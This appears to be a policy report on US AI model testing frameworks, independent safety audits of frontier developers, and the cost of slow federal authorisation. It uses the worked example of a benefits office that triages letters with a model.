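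The government finished the framework by its August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The government didn't disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

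The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends publishing the criteria for trusted partners and using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they don't depend on developers for money. These changes would separate the two jobs and might catch mistakes. They would do less to make the scheme independent of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, would choose the assessors.

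The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now known as CAISSI, has also faced questions about its independence. A White House office recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

The benefits office would learn little about its letters or its servers from even a well-run test of hacking ability. The result would be more useful for deciding how tightly to restrict an agent's network access.

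### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the leading AI developers' safety and security together. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction. Auditors would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because testing one component can give a misleading picture of the overall risk.

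The proposal has four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they could rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced, and say that the top two aren't yet feasible. A buyer who sees that a developer has "passed an audit" should therefore ask at which level.

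Some outside audits may start soon. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, after the companies are due to have chosen their auditors.

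Companies will also choose who audits them, as Microsoft did in the FedRAMP review of GCC High. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

A more basic problem, according to Gekker and colleagues, is that organisations and regulators "still lack practical ways to verify" compliance with the growing number of AI security standards. For some attacks specific to AI, reliable testing tools don't exist yet. Their agenda draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked audit methods seventh in importance among the field's priorities.

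Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could profit from more demand for audits. They disclose this conflict, and independent reviewers checked the paper with it in mind. The paper's finding is also plausible given how little the GCC High reviewers could establish about a conventional cloud service.

One of the most useful projects they suggest is to study whether audits work, by checking whether different assessors reach the same conclusion and whether organisations with good results have fewer incidents. Until someone does this research, a good audit result justifies some confidence in a developer, but nobody knows how much.

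### The objection that approval is already too slow

Carroll argues that the federal authorisation process is slow and duplicative, and that the delay is a security risk because fixes have to wait for approval. A former intelligence officer quoted in the brief believed that civilians had died because of software problems while critical fixes waited for authorisation. Anyone who wants to add model tests to this process has to take the harm from delay seriously.

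The size of the problem is uncertain. Carroll looked for baseline figures on how long authorisation takes and found none. The best numbers in the brief come from one cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, which may not be typical. The projects took up to 36 months, and more than half had delays in getting credentials or access to online portals. For projects that lasted over a year, unclear or inaccessible expectations were one reported cause.

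Carroll concludes that first-time applicants lose much of their time early on, while they look for an official with the right authority and try to learn what that official wants. Dropping the model tests would not shorten this early stage.

The benefits office can estimate how long its own tests will take. If two people each spend three minutes checking each of 3,000 summaries, that takes 300 hours. Reading 20,000 letters for one minute each, to find 400 urgent ones, takes about 333 more. The total is about a month's work for four people, which is a lot for a small office but far less than 36 months.

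Waiting also harms claimants. Without the model, none of the 2,000 urgent letters that arrive each month gets priority. A model with 90% recall would flag 1,800 of them, so holding everything back for a month to fix the Spanish gap could delay help for most of those 1,800 people. The office would do better to start with flags for English letters, have staff read the Spanish ones, and leave automatic emails until later.

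Even that has a risk, because caseworkers who open flagged letters first may take longer to reach the others. An urgent letter that the model misses could wait longer than it would have without the model. During the limited release, the office should measure how long unflagged letters wait.

Some of Carroll's proposals would save time without weakening the evidence. Agencies could publish the controls that matter most and use a common machine-readable format. Shared platforms that the government has already authorised can meet more than 80% of the required controls for software designed to run on them. A team whose system needs 300 controls would then have fewer than 60 left to meet.

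Another proposal is riskier for models. Carroll suggests that one valid authorisation should, by default, allow a system in certain classes to be used across the military, with continuous attacks by automated AI red teams and exceptions for high-risk systems. This could work well for platform controls that are the same everywhere. But automated attacks are not designed to detect a fall in recall from 90% to 76% in a town with more handwritten letters, because no attack caused it. This default would also need a short local test of the system's behaviour.

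Carroll also warns that a package that "looks right" gets through more easily, whatever the system's actual security. The office can use its decision file to cut such paperwork. If a document doesn't support any row in the file, and no law requires it, staff can stop producing it and spend the time reading letters.
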